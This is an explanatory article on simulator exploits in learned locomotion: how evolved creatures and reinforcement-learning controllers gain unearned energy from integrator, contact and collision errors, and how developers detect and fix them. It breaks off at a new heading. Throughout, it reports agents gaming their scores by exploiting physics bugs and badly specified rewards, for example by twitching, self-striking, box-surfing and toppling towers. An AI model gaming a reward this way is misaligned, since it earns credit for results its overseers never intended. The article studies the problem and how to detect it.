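# Simulator exploits in learned locomotion: how controllers use errors in simulated physics, and how developers find and fix them

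## How a simulator computes motion, and what counts as an exploit

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move under forces. Engineers and researchers use simulators to develop controllers for machines that walk, swim or jump. A controller (or policy) is the program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that learning a stable two-legged gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that would mean months of continuous running, with wear, breakages and someone on hand to reset the machine after each fall. A simulator runs faster than real time and in many copies at once, and a simulated fall damages nothing.

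The controller learns to move in simulated physics, which only approximates real physics. An artifact is any motion or force that comes from the approximation. Most artifacts do little harm, but sometimes a controller learns to use one because it earns more reward than the intended movement. The simulated body may then glide without stepping, hover, or swim impossibly fast. These are simulator exploits, behaviors that score well because of an error in the simulated physics and would fail under correct physics.

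### One cycle of the simulation

*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robotics simulator into two layers. The upper layer adds scenery, cameras, robot models and test tasks. The lower layer, the physics engine, computes how robots and objects move, and simulator exploits arise there.

An engine advances time in increments of Δt, the time step, which is often a few milliseconds. At the start of each cycle, the controller reads joint angles, velocities and other sensor values and issues motor commands, which the engine turns into torques at the joints. The engine adds gravity and any joint springs or dampers, then calculates how the body would accelerate if it touched nothing. Next, collision detection takes each pair of shapes that might touch and finds a point on each and the signed distance between them, positive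 for a gap and negative for an overlap (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026, *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*). An overlap between two bodies that should only touch is called a penetration. The contact model then computes the forces where bodies meet. Finally, the integrator uses the forces to compute the velocities and positions one time step later. The sensors read this new state and the cycle starts again.

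MuJoCo is a physics engine popular with researchers who train controllers by trial and error. Its documentation divides the cycle into 25 stages and puts collision detection before the motor forces, though the logic is the same. The first stage and another near the end reset the simulation if they find invalid or extremely large numbers. These checks catch severe instability, but a body can gain a little energy at every step without triggering them.

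Errors enter even when nothing touches anything. Most simulators use an integrator that goes by the name of symplectic or semi-implicit Euler:

$$v^{+} = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad q^{+} = q + v^{+}\,\Delta t$$

Here *v* is velocity, *q* position, *a* acceleration, and the plus sign marks values at the end of the step. The new position uses the new velocity, whereas explicit Euler uses the old velocity in the second formula. This difference affects energy. For a body of mass *m* in free fall, *a* = −*g*, and the sum of kinetic and gravitational energy, which should stay constant, falls by ½*mg*²Δt² per step under the semi-implicit rule and rises by the same amount under the explicit one. For a 10 kg body and a step of 2 milliseconds, the error is about one joule per second. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the documentation chapter on the engine's mathematics, rates the semi-implicit form strictly better,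 and the engine does not offer the explicit one.

The same chapter describes a complicated pendulum that should conserve energy. Simulations of this pendulum diverge quickly with two of MuJoCo's integrators, lose energy with a third, and conserve it well with a fourth, which calculates the forces several times per step.

A shorter time step improves all the integrators but slows the simulation down. MuJoCo's developers think the time step may be the most important setting users can adjust. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, cites an older comparison in which engines dropped the object in the hand when their time step was too long to be stable. Such engines "effectively simulate a different physics model." The survey also found that no engine's own paper states a default time step, so readers often cannot tell how close a published result is to the stability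 limit.

### Three ways to treat contact

Real contact forces come from atoms that repel one another and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform. Nobody can simulate that for a whole robot, so contact models are designed to reproduce only the visible effects. Beker and colleagues reduce these to two: surfaces do not pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy.

The oldest way to simulate contact is with a penalty spring. The engine lets bodies overlap and pushes them apart with a force that grows with the depth of penetration, usually with a damping term that depends on how fast the depth is changing. If the time step is too long, the spring can add energy. Suppose a 0.1 kg foot comes down at 1 m/s onto a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, enough that a 10 kg robot standing on it would sink about a millimetre. There is no damping, and the time step is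 2 milliseconds. If the foot crosses the surface just after one check, it is 2 mm deep at the next, and no force has slowed it yet. The spring then pushes with 200 newtons for a full step, which changes the foot's velocity by 4 m/s upward. The foot leaves at 3 m/s, and its kinetic energy has risen from 0.05 to 0.45 joules with no motor involved. With a 1-millisecond time step, the foot would leave at 1 m/s, the same speed at which it arrived.

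A stiff penalty spring makes the simulation less stable. A softer spring reduces this problem but lets feet sink visibly into the floor. MuJoCo's developers also object that the spring force depends only on position and velocity and ignores the other forces on the body, so the simulator introduces a new error at every step while correcting the previous one.

Hard constraints do away with the spring. The rule, in the notation of Beker and colleagues, is

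$$0 \le d \;\perp\; f_n \ge 0$$

where *d* is the gap between two surfaces and *fₙ* the force pressing them apart. Neither may be negative and their product must be zero, so there is a gap or a force but never both. In practice the engine looks for the impulse (force times Δt) that leaves the surfaces not approaching each other at the end of the step. For the foot in the example the answer is 0.1 newton-seconds. It stops dead, whatever the time step.

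Calculating the contact forces is easy with one foot on the ground. With many contacts and friction, each force alters all the others, and finding an exact solution can be extremely hard in the worst case, so engines approximate. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* explains that its PhysX engine goes through all the constraints a set number of times, by default four passes that correct both position and velocity and one that corrects velocity alone. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) reports that Bullet, an engine that began in computer graphics, may also return an unfinished answer when it reaches its maximum number of passes. Hard-constraint engines leave out the slight give of real materials and are meant to prevent any overlap between bodies. In practice some overlap remains, and the engine has to remove it by pushing the bodies apart. This push is called depenetration,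 and it can throw objects. These engines also commonly distort friction. Coulomb's law allows equal grip in every direction along the ground, but they replace its circular limit with a polygon, which biases friction toward the corners.

MuJoCo uses soft constraints, a middle course. At each contact the engine first works out two accelerations: *a₀*, the one the bodies would have with no contact force, and *a*ref, the one a spring and damper would call for. Roughly, and exactly only in simple cases, the acceleration that results is

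$$a = d_{\text{imp}}\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1 - d_{\text{imp}})\,a_{0}$$

where the impedance *d*imp lies strictly between 0 and 1. Near 1 the contact is almost hard, near 0 it is hardly there. Unlike a penalty spring, the calculation takes the other forces on the body into account, and it always has a single best solution that standard methods can find.

The drawback is that contact force and separation can occur together. A foot can't begin to slip without also lifting slightly off the ground, and friction may remove less energy than it should. Beker and colleagues name two artifacts of such relaxations, lift-off and creep. For one close relative of MuJoCo's method, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives the distance at which contact force can act as the time step Δt times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. For a foot that slides at 1 m/s with a coefficient of 0.8 and a 2 millisecond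 step, that distance is 1.6 mm. MuJoCo's developers reply that real robot feet are soft, that soft materials do push while they separate, and that hard contact is just as much an approximation. This justifies softness that somebody has matched to a real material, but not a default setting.

Every engine makes this kind of trade-off. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compared the main formulations in a common code base and concluded that some widely used approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. Some errors also arise before the contact model runs. Beker and colleagues cite a test of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct contact information in every case.

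### Why a search cannot tell an error from a gait

These controllers develop their movements through automated trial and error rather than hand programming. Evolutionary methods start with a population of random candidates, run each in the simulator, and score it, for example by distance covered. They keep the best, copy them with random changes, and repeat for many generations. The body may evolve along with its controller. Reinforcement learning usually works on one controller at a time. The controller tries actions with some randomness and receives a number, the reward, at each step. An algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

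Either way, the only verdict on a movement is its score. Wong and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a controller π as its score in simulation minus its score on the physical robot. Turn the definition around and it reads

$$\psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi) + G(\pi)$$

Training raises the left side of the equation. A better gait raises the first term on the right, better use of the simulator's errors raises *G*, and both gains count equally. The search can't separate the two terms without *ψ*real, which the simulator was meant to replace.

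The number of trials also matters, because an artifact that occurs by accident in one footfall out of a hundred thousand will occur about a hundred times in ten million footfalls. Each time it raises the score, the search makes it more likely. The foot on the penalty spring left at 3 m/s because it had landed just after a check. If it had landed midway between two checks, it would have left at 1 m/s, so a controller that happens to land the foot just after a check triples the rebound speed.

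*Physical AI* (October 2026), a survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists artifacts that reinforcement learning can favor: interpenetration, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. According to the survey, which of these a search can find depends on the time step, the collision shapes, the solver's tolerance and the softness of the constraints. As a low-effort safeguard, it proposes replaying a sample of successful runs with a smaller time step, tighter tolerances or slightly different contact parameters, and discarding any behavior that no longer succeeds.

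The proposal is sensible, but replaying recorded motor commands at a new time step, without sensor feedback, may make a robot with a sound gait fall. According to MuJoCo's documentation, tiny numerical differences grow quickly once contacts occur, both in any simulator and in the real world. It is fairer to rerun the controller with its sensors on and compare whether it succeeds, not whether it follows the same path.

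### Exploits, bad rewards and plain inaccuracy

Only some surprising results are simulator exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes one from a 2020 experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo playground with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to build forts, but the seekers eventually got around the forts because a bug in the simulated physics let them surf on top of boxes.

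A badly specified reward can produce unintended behavior even when the simulator has no bug. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute trained a controller to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, which a real bicycle can also do. Similarly, the tall creatures in Karl Sims's 1994 experiments did not need a bug to reach their target by falling over.

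Simulators also make errors that no controller uses. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated can that flies out of its basket when the physics engine corrects an overlap. The robot that was supposed to put the can there loses points, so training doesn't reward triggering the error.

Correcting the physics stops the surfing, but the bicycle still circles and the can stays in the basket. The cases therefore need different remedies. A new reward can reduce what a controller gains from exploiting a particular fault in the contact model, but it doesn't correct the fault.

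Some exploits fit more than one category. *AI Finds A Way* describes an earlier hide-and-seek bug that could have fit several, because the researchers fixed it by changing both the reward and the environment. The agents kept finding bugs in the physics afterwards. An artifact can also go unused for a long time before a controller comes to depend on it. Wong and colleagues report an example from indoor navigation, where the default collision response let an agent slide along a wall it had run into, and agents learned to exploit this. The correlation between results in simulation and on real robots was 0.603 with the default response and 0.875 with a tuned one. The sliding was only an inaccuracy until agents started planning routes that relied on it, so whether something is an exploit depends on the agent's behavior as well as the bug.

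### The energy balance

One check needs neither a second simulator nor a robot. For a robot on fixed ground with no other source of power,

$$\Delta E_{\text{kinetic}} + \Delta E_{\text{gravitational}} + \Delta E_{\text{elastic}} \;\le\; W_{\text{motors}}, \qquad W_{\text{motors}} = \int \sum_i \tau_i\,\dot q_i \, dt$$

where *τᵢ* is the torque of motor *i* and *q̇ᵢ* the speed of its joint. The gain in the energy of motion, height and springs cannot exceed the net work of the motors. Fixed ground has nothing to contribute. It does not move, so its upward push does no work. Friction from it opposes sliding, and a springy sole returns at most what it stored, which the elastic term counts. Damping and impacts only take energy away, hence the inequality. Wind, water currents, a moving platform or a shove from outside would each need a term of its own on the right.

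In a simulator, the integral becomes a sum over time steps, and the energy check allows some tolerance for integrator error like that seen in free fall. The foot that came down with 0.05 joules and left with 0.45 fails this check. So does a robot with badly chosen joint damping, which is a less obvious source of free energy. MuJoCo lets users define nonlinear damping but does not check the coefficients, and wrong ones add energy to the joint. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) uses the idea in training, with a measure of energy violation meant to keep a controller from exploiting the "free energy" of integration errors.

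Failing the energy balance by more than the tolerance is strong evidence of an artifact, but passing proves much less because walking wastes so much energy. Suppose a 10 kg robot walks on level ground at a steady 1 m/s while its motors supply 50 watts. Its mechanical energy stays about constant, and all 50 watts go into friction, damping and footfalls. If a faulty contact then pushes the robot forward with 5 newtons, it adds 5 watts. This is far less than the 50 watts being lost, so the robot still passes. Yet 5 newtons is about a twentieth of the robot's weight, enough to provide much of its forward propulsion on a slippery floor.

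NVIDIA warns that the velocity a user reads from PhysX may not match a body's change in position between steps, because correcting an overlap moves the body without changing the velocity that carries over. A body that crept sideways through these corrections alone could show no kinetic energy, so an energy check could miss it. Comparing the body's actual displacement with its reported velocity would reveal the motion. A momentum check helps detect false sideways forces in flight, because a robot that touches nothing in still air cannot change its horizontal speed.

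## Evolved creatures that twitched and struck themselves, 1994

In 1994 Karl Sims, a researcher at the computer maker Thinking Machines, evolved simulated animals made of rectangular blocks. Earlier researchers had designed stick figures themselves and evolved the controllers, but Sims evolved the bodies too. This gave the search more ways to exploit an error in the simulator, since it could change the size of a limb as easily as the signal that drove it.

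### One set of genes for body and controller

Each creature's genetic description was a graph. Each node specified a block's dimensions, the joint that connected it to the previous block, and how far that joint could turn before a spring pushed it back. The links between nodes specified the position, angle and scale at which the next block attached. A node could link to itself, or several times to the same other node, so a short description could produce a long snake or four matching flippers.

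Every node also held a small control network, which the program copied along with the block. The network received the joint angles and, on land, readings from touch sensors on the block's faces. Its units added, multiplied, compared or smoothed these inputs, and the network sent the results to the joints as forces. Some units produced a wave even when their inputs stayed constant, so a creature could shake a limb with very little circuitry.

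A typical population had 300 creatures. Each spent about ten simulated seconds in its world and received a score. The best fifth survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. Some offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and others combined two parents. A run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 bodies and took around three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine, a parallel computer from Thinking Machines.

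For swimming, Sims turned off gravity, added drag, and scored creatures by how far their centre of mass moved from its starting point. Speed late in the trial counted for more, so that a single push at the start would not win. He scored walkers on horizontal speed and jumpers on the maximum height of their lowest part. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video, shows winners swimming, jumping and competing for a green cube. Another video includes "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes in which creatures cheated in unexpected ways.

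*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of the failures. Lehman and Clune's team asked for surprising results on the mailing lists of researchers who work with simulated evolution, received some 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The people behind each chosen story became co-authors, including Sims, so the account is first-hand. However, it was published 24 years after the event and gives no speeds, heights or code for his exploits.

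### Swimmers that twitched

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors when motion was faster. Some swimmers gained what amounted to free energy by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies, and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

The arithmetic below illustrates how that can happen, but it is not a reconstruction of Sims's code. The time step *h* is 1/30 second, which is one frame of video and about the longest step his finished simulator normally took.

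Take a mass on a spring that would swing with angular frequency ω. A limb pressed against one of Sims's joint limits is roughly such a system. Explicit Euler moves it forward by

$$x^{+} = x + h\,v, \qquad v^{+} = v - h\,\omega^2 x$$

The energy per unit of mass is ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²). When the new values go into this formula, the two terms that contain the product *xv* cancel, and what remains is

$$E^{+} = \left(1 + (\omega h)^2\right)E$$

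So the energy grows at every step, wherever the mass is in its swing. Each step multiplies the energy by about 1.01 at half a swing per second, the pace of a slow paddle stroke, and by about 2.1 at five swings per second. After ten steps, or a third of a second, the slow oscillator has 12% more energy than it started with, and the fast one has about 1,600 times its original energy.

In water, drag can cancel the error for slow movements, so a simulator like this can look fine for every creature that paddles at a natural pace. If drag opposes the motion with a force *cv* on a part of mass *m*, the average growth factor for a swinging part is 1 − *hc*/*m* + (ω*h*)², and the energy grows only if ω²*h* exceeds *c*/*m*. At half a swing per second, a *c*/*m* of 0.33 per second is enough to cancel the gain. At five swings per second, it takes a hundred times as much.

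Drag can also create energy by itself. The water in Sims's simulator pushed back on each moving face in proportion to the face's area and its speed. For a part that feels nothing but drag, one Euler step gives

$$v^{+} = \left(1 - \frac{hc}{m}\right)v$$

If *hc*/*m* is below 1, the part slows down as it should. Between 1 and 2, it reverses direction at every step but still loses speed. Above 2, it reverses at every step and gains speed. With *hc*/*m* at 2.5, the part reverses thirty times a second and after ten steps is moving 58 times as fast as at the start. On screen, this would look like a violent twitch.

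The drag error appears first in small parts. Drag grows with area and mass with volume, so a block scaled down to one tenth the length has ten times the *c*/*m*. Small parts were also the easiest to shake quickly, because Sims tied muscle strength to cross-section. Semi-implicit Euler would fix the spring error but not the drag error, because it still computes drag from the old velocity, which leaves the factor 1 − *hc*/*m* unchanged.

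It is unclear from the anecdote whether Sims's swimmers got their extra energy from the springs, the drag or something else. The spring and drag mechanisms both reward small parts that move fast, and both give the creature energy that its muscles never supplied, so an energy balance would have caught either one. Flapping turns this energy into travel when the part pushes harder on the water in one direction than in the other, because the reaction then moves the body.

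### Jumpers that struck their own corners

The jumpers exploited a fault in the code that detected and resolved collisions. If a creature brought the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air.

No real animal can take off like this. When one part of a body strikes another, the two forces are equal and opposite, so they cancel for the body as a whole. A collision can't add energy either. An animal can jump by pushing down on the ground, but its muscles have to supply the energy.

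Faulty collision code can break either rule. It may push one part harder than the other, which lifts the body directly. Or it may drive both parts away from each other with more energy than they had before the collision, and the lower part then kicks against the ground. Lehman and colleagues do not identify the fault. Corners are a likely source, because an engine can push two flat faces apart at right angles to their surfaces but has to choose a direction at a corner. Sims's finished simulator also let neighbouring blocks overlap near their joint, and it cut back the shape of the smaller block before checking for a collision.

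In an essay in *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar Hayles tells a similar story, without giving a source, about creatures that grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, exploiting a bug in the conservation of momentum. The first-hand account includes corners but no paddles, so the paddle version may be a retelling of the same bug, and it is safer not to count it as a separate case.

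### Towers that fell over

Sims also had to deal with a third kind of cheat, which involved no error in the physics. On land, the first creatures that evolved for speed were tall and rigid, and they reached a high average speed over the ten seconds by falling over. Some also somersaulted to extend the motion.

The towers fell as real ones would. Gravity turned the energy stored in their starting height into motion at the normal rate, so they would pass a check of energy conservation with their muscles switched off. Sims changed the trial without altering the laws of motion. Before scoring began, the program ran each body with no muscle forces and no friction until its centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. In the contests over the cube, he also made taller creatures start further back, because they could otherwise win by falling on it.

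Peter Krcah, who later bred jumpers in a different simulator, ran into similar problems twice. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some evolved into tall static towers and scored well without moving. He then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Scores improved almost tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads that kicked off, toppled head first and swung their feet into the air. A score based on whichever block is lowest at each moment would not have rewarded this, since some part of the pole always stays near the ground.

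The towers and the poles could work in a different simulator, whereas the twitching swimmers depended on a particular integrator and the corner-striking jumpers on particular collision code. All of them look like successes in a table of scores, and Krcah noticed the poles only because he looked at the creatures.

### The safeguards in the finished simulator

By the time Sims published, he had replaced the Euler method with Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, an integrator that evaluates the forces several times within each step and combines the results. It makes an extra evaluation to estimate the error, and shortens the step if the estimate is too large. It usually took between one and five steps per video frame.

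For the oscillator at five swings per second, an ordinary fourth-order Runge-Kutta step of 1/30 second loses 1.6% of the energy, while an explicit Euler step more than doubles it. Runge-Kutta helps much less with drag. Runaway growth begins when *hc*/*m* reaches about 2.8 instead of 2, so a slightly smaller flipper could still set it off. The error estimate provides most of the protection against this, because a part that reverses direction at every step produces a large error, which forces the integrator to take a shorter step.

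As another safeguard, the simulator went back and shortened the previous step when a collision made two blocks, or a block and the ground, overlap by more than a set tolerance. This limited the energy a penalty spring could add. Sims used such springs only for slow contacts and handled fast ones with impulses.

The program also checked each creature's body before its trial. Random genes sometimes produced a creature whose blocks overlapped from the start. The collision code pushes overlapping blocks apart, which may give the creature speed it didn't generate itself. The program gave the collision code a short time to separate the blocks. Creatures whose blocks still overlapped, or that had too many parts, scored zero and left no offspring.

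The finished simulator may still have had exploits. Lehman and colleagues say that after the patches the creatures evolved many ways of moving that did not violate the laws of physics, but Sims published no energy measurements or comparison with a second simulator. Sims also deliberately simplified the water. It never moved, so a flipper could not create a current or push against another flipper's wake. The swimming still looked realistic, which was enough for animation.

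### Ready-made engines brought the instability back

Sims wrote physics code specifically for his creatures and ran it on a parallel supercomputer. By the end of the decade, ordinary PCs were fast enough, and companies had begun to sell general physics engines. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (2001) describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on one of these engines, MathEngine. Both worked for the company that made it, which makes their complaints about it more credible.

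They replaced the blocks with round-ended cylinders because an engine can check these for collisions much faster. They also replaced the raw joint forces with controllers that turned each joint toward a target angle, and useful movements evolved much sooner. The time step was usually 0.05 seconds, 1.5 times as long as a video frame in Sims's work.

Despite limits on the joint forces, some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that time step. Numerical errors built up until the constraint solver, the part of the engine that holds joints together and keeps bodies apart, could not find a solution. The integrator then produced wrong velocities and the creature "exploded", its parts flying off in random directions.

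Water may have made this worse, though Taylor and Massey do not trace the explosions to a single cause. In their simulation, drag grew with the square of the speed. If a program computes such a force once per step, each step multiplies the velocity by 1 − *hk*|*v*|/*m*, where *k* sets the strength of the drag. This factor depends on the speed, so a part that is stable at low speed becomes unstable above a certain speed.

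Taylor and Massey counted MathEngine's warnings of impending trouble and stopped any creature that exceeded a threshold, which avoided slowing the runs with a shorter time step. They also stopped a trial at once if it showed signs of an explosion, such as very high velocities. Like MuJoCo's automatic resets, these checks could miss a slow gain in energy.

They do not report that any creature won by exploding, so the explosions are artifacts rather than proven exploits. Evolution could still have favored them, since distance earned points and an explosion produces a great deal of speed. A newer version of MathEngine was much more stable, but after trying it and other engines such as Havok, they concluded that all had weaknesses in some situations and that evolution would "almost inevitably" run into them.

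Creatures also exploited flaws in the scoring again. Some swimmers pushed off once and coasted. They beat most random creatures in the early generations, so whole populations got stuck with that trick. Giving extra weight to later movement, as Sims had done, helped only somewhat. Other creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried other measures, such as scoring the body part that had moved least, but found that creatures could often score well without behaving as intended.

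Two projects in their review treated simulator errors differently because the researchers wanted different things from the simulation. Thomas Ray used the same version of MathEngine and chose the parents by eye. He liked some of the instabilities and bred creatures whose parts flew off and then came back together, rejecting only those the engine could not put back together. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack wanted physical robots, so they simulated crawlers as a series of balanced poses. This method suits only slow movement, but it leaves no momentum for an integrator to miscalculate. The robots they built from the results behaved much like their simulated versions, though the exact measurements differed.

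In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults* (2006), Chaumont, Egli and Adami reported another rebuild of Sims's system, this time on the free Open Dynamics Engine. Their creatures evolved many of the same ways of walking as Sims's. The researchers then bred creatures to throw a block as far as possible. The best throwers swung bats, kicked the block or turned somersaults before letting go.

Chaumont and colleagues report no exploits of the physics. Their setup removed two likely sources. The engine had no fluid simulation, so there were no swimmers, and they limited each hinge to one axis to keep the simulation as stable as possible. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no exploits occurred. Thrown blocks often rolled a long way after landing, so part of each score depended on how the engine handled a spinning block on the ground. Their program could switch between engines, so they could have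 tested the best throwers in a different one. They describe no such test, and present the feature as a way to take advantage of upgrades and move to other operating systems.

### Free debugging, or a poor way to test

Lehman and colleagues call one benefit of these exploits "automated bug discovery". Evolution exposes bugs that researchers rarely know about and that would otherwise stay in the simulator. Their examples include Sims's creatures, soft robots that drew energy from sinking into the ground, and the robots in NERO, a 2005 video game whose characters evolved during play. Players placed walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over the walls. This exposed a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine that NERO ran on.

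Their best evidence comes from outside locomotion. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a program to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once and differed greatly from one another, which made him suspicious. The programs were using forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero and therefore calculated no strain on the plane or the pilot. The experiment led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, which others later recognized as early work in a field of its own.

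Sims was less keen. He warned in 1994, in a passage that Hayles quotes, that any energy leaks, or even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He said this could be an amusing but lazy way to debug a simulator, and was "not necessarily the most practical".

One anecdote supports him. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point, which their energy model didn't rule out. They fixed the model, evolution broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the physicists may have wanted a problem solver rather than an "edge case detector". The 2020 journal version omits this guess and renames the category "unintended debugging".

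Evolution is good at producing extreme situations that no programmer would think to test, but it exposes only the errors that raise the score. A contact error that wrongly slows a creature can stay in the simulator for years, because selection favors creatures that avoid it. The search also doesn't identify the errors it exploits, so someone has to notice that a jumper is flying too high, trace and fix the fault, and run the evolution again. An error that adds 5% to a swimmer's speed may never attract attention.

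Feldt's proposal avoids part of the problem, because in software testing the search is meant to find faults. A developer could apply the same idea to a physics engine by rewarding creatures for gaining energy that their muscles did not supply, instead of for distance. High scores would then indicate faults in the engine rather than good swimming.

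## Bodies that glide by sinking into the ground or into themselves

Sims's creatures gained free energy by twitching or hitting themselves. Almost twenty years later, soft robots in a simulator at Cornell University gained it by sinking into the floor.

### Soft robots and a floor that pushed back

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved robots made of small elastic cubes, or voxels, on a grid of up to 1,000. Two of the four materials acted as muscle, swelling and shrinking by 20% at a fixed rhythm, with one expanding while the other contracted. The other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. No controller steered the muscles, so evolution could improve a robot only by changing its body. Each run kept a population of 30 for 1,000 generations and scored each robot by how far its centre of mass travelled in ten muscle cycles.

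The simulator, VoxCAD, saved computing time by choosing a time step to suit each body. According to Lehman, Cheney and colleagues, it used a shorter step for bodies with many cells because it treated them as less stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, in effect selecting for a time step that was too long. The robots' lowest cells could then pass into the ground between one check and the next. When the engine pushed them out again, it added energy that no muscle had produced. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

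The 2013 paper does not mention any of this, and the later account gives no speeds or step sizes. It also does not quite match the published description of VoxCAD. Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, limit the time step by

$$\Delta t < \frac{1}{2\pi\,\omega_{\max}}, \qquad \omega_{\max} = \max\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

where *k* is the stiffness of the bond between two neighbouring voxels and *m* the lighter of their masses. The number of voxels does not appear in this rule. It may matter indirectly, because a body made of a few soft voxels has no stiff bond to keep the step short. Cheney's team may also have used a different version of the rule.

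The floor was soft as well. A very stiff floor would have required a shorter time step, so Hiller and Lipson made it only as stiff as the voxel touching it. They acknowledged that this "allows significant floor penetration in some cases".

### The energy in an undetected overlap

Suppose a 1 kg body comes down at 2 m/s onto a penalty spring with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m and no damping. The engine checks for contact every 10 ms. If the body crosses the surface just after a check, it is 2 cm deep at the next one. Nothing has slowed it yet, so it still has its 2 J of kinetic energy. But a spring compressed by 2 cm also holds ½ × 20,000 × 0.02² = 4 J, and the body did no work to compress it. A real body would have to use its kinetic energy to compress the spring, and 2 J would take it only 1.4 cm deep.

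A shorter time step reduces the error quickly. The table gives the worst case for three steps, leaving out gravity during the impact.

| Time step | Depth at detection | Unearned energy in the spring | Rebound speed if the body receives all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 2 cm | 4 J | 3.5 m/s |
| 5 ms | 1 cm | 1 J | 2.4 m/s |
| 1 ms | 2 mm | 0.04 J | 2.02 m/s |

The depth is the speed times the time step, and the spring's energy grows with the square of the depth. A step ten times shorter therefore cuts the unearned energy a hundredfold. Divided by the kinetic energy, the unearned energy is

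$$\frac{\tfrac12 k (v\,\Delta t)^2}{\tfrac12 m v^2} = \frac{k\,\Delta t^2}{m}$$

The speed cancels out, so slow and fast landings gain the same fraction. Under Hiller and Lipson's published rule, that fraction is at most 1/(2π)², or about 2.5%, if the floor is no stiffer than the stiffest bond in the body. This is too little for one landing to throw a robot into the air, which suggests that the exploited rule allowed much longer time steps.

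The integrator determines how much of the 4 J the body receives. An accurate calculation from the moment of detection would return all of it. Explicit Euler would add more energy on the way out and eject the body at 14 m/s. Semi-implicit Euler, which VoxCAD used, would apply 400 newtons for one full step and send the body back at exactly 2 m/s, with no gain. The lack of gain is a coincidence of these numbers, since the same method with a 12 ms step would send the body back at 3.8 m/s.

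An upward push alone cannot move a robot sideways, so the drift probably came from friction. In VoxCAD, the friction on a voxel increases with the load on it, and a voxel off the ground has none. A shaking robot can therefore grip with one part while another skips forward, and a lopsided body will tend to skip in one direction. A toy bug with a vibrating motor crosses a table in the same way, but its energy comes from a battery, while the robot's comes from an error in the simulator.

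A viewer can see only the worst effects of a bad time step. *Step Size is a Consequential Parameter in Continuous Cellular Automata* includes a demonstration with small two-wheeled robots in PyBullet, the Python version of the Bullet engine, at time steps from 1/24,000 of a second to about 0.42 seconds. At the longest, the robots plunge through the ground and slowly rise again. At 1/24 of a second, ten times the default, the motion still looks plausible, but the robots do not end up in the same places. A search that scores controllers by distance could exploit differences that look harmless on screen.

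### What each patch fixed

Lehman and colleagues list three changes that made the soft robots' movement more realistic. Cheney's team set a higher minimum size, adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce ground penetration, and increased the damping of contacts with the ground.

The minimum size stopped evolution from producing the tiny bodies that received the longest time steps. It did not change the contact calculation, so a larger body that received a long step for another reason could still sink in. The new time-step rule addressed the error itself by shortening the distance a cell moves between checks, so the cell cannot sink as deep before the engine responds.

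Damping removes energy from the rebound before the robot can turn it into travel, but only if the time step is already short enough. VoxCAD's contact damping can be set anywhere from zero to critical, the level at which a spring returns to rest without bouncing. For the 1 kg body, critical damping gives a force of 283 newtons for each metre per second. With a 10 ms step, the damper and spring together push with 966 newtons for the whole step, and the body leaves at 7.7 m/s, far faster than without damping. With a 1 ms step, the same damper brings the body to rest. More damping also takes energy from robots that jump without exploiting the error, so it can change which gaits perform best.

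It is unclear whether any robot in the 2013 paper still used the trick. In some runs, Cheney and colleagues penalized size, so that a robot with 400 voxels out of 1,000 kept only 60% of its distance score. Robots with a gait they named "Jitter" evolved only in runs with a penalty, and pushed themselves forward by bouncing a long back section up and down. A bouncing elastic body can travel under correct physics, but the gait's name and the pressure toward small bodies are reasons to suspect the trick. The researchers archived every evolved robot with the source code and settings, so anyone could rerun the Jitter robots with a shorter time step to see whether they slow down.

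Overlap with the ground can be a deliberate modeling choice rather than a fault. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in MuJoCo with deliberately soft contacts, so that a humanoid's feet sink in as they would on soft ground. Sinking gives the body free energy only if the ground returns more energy than the foot put in.

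### One leg inside the other

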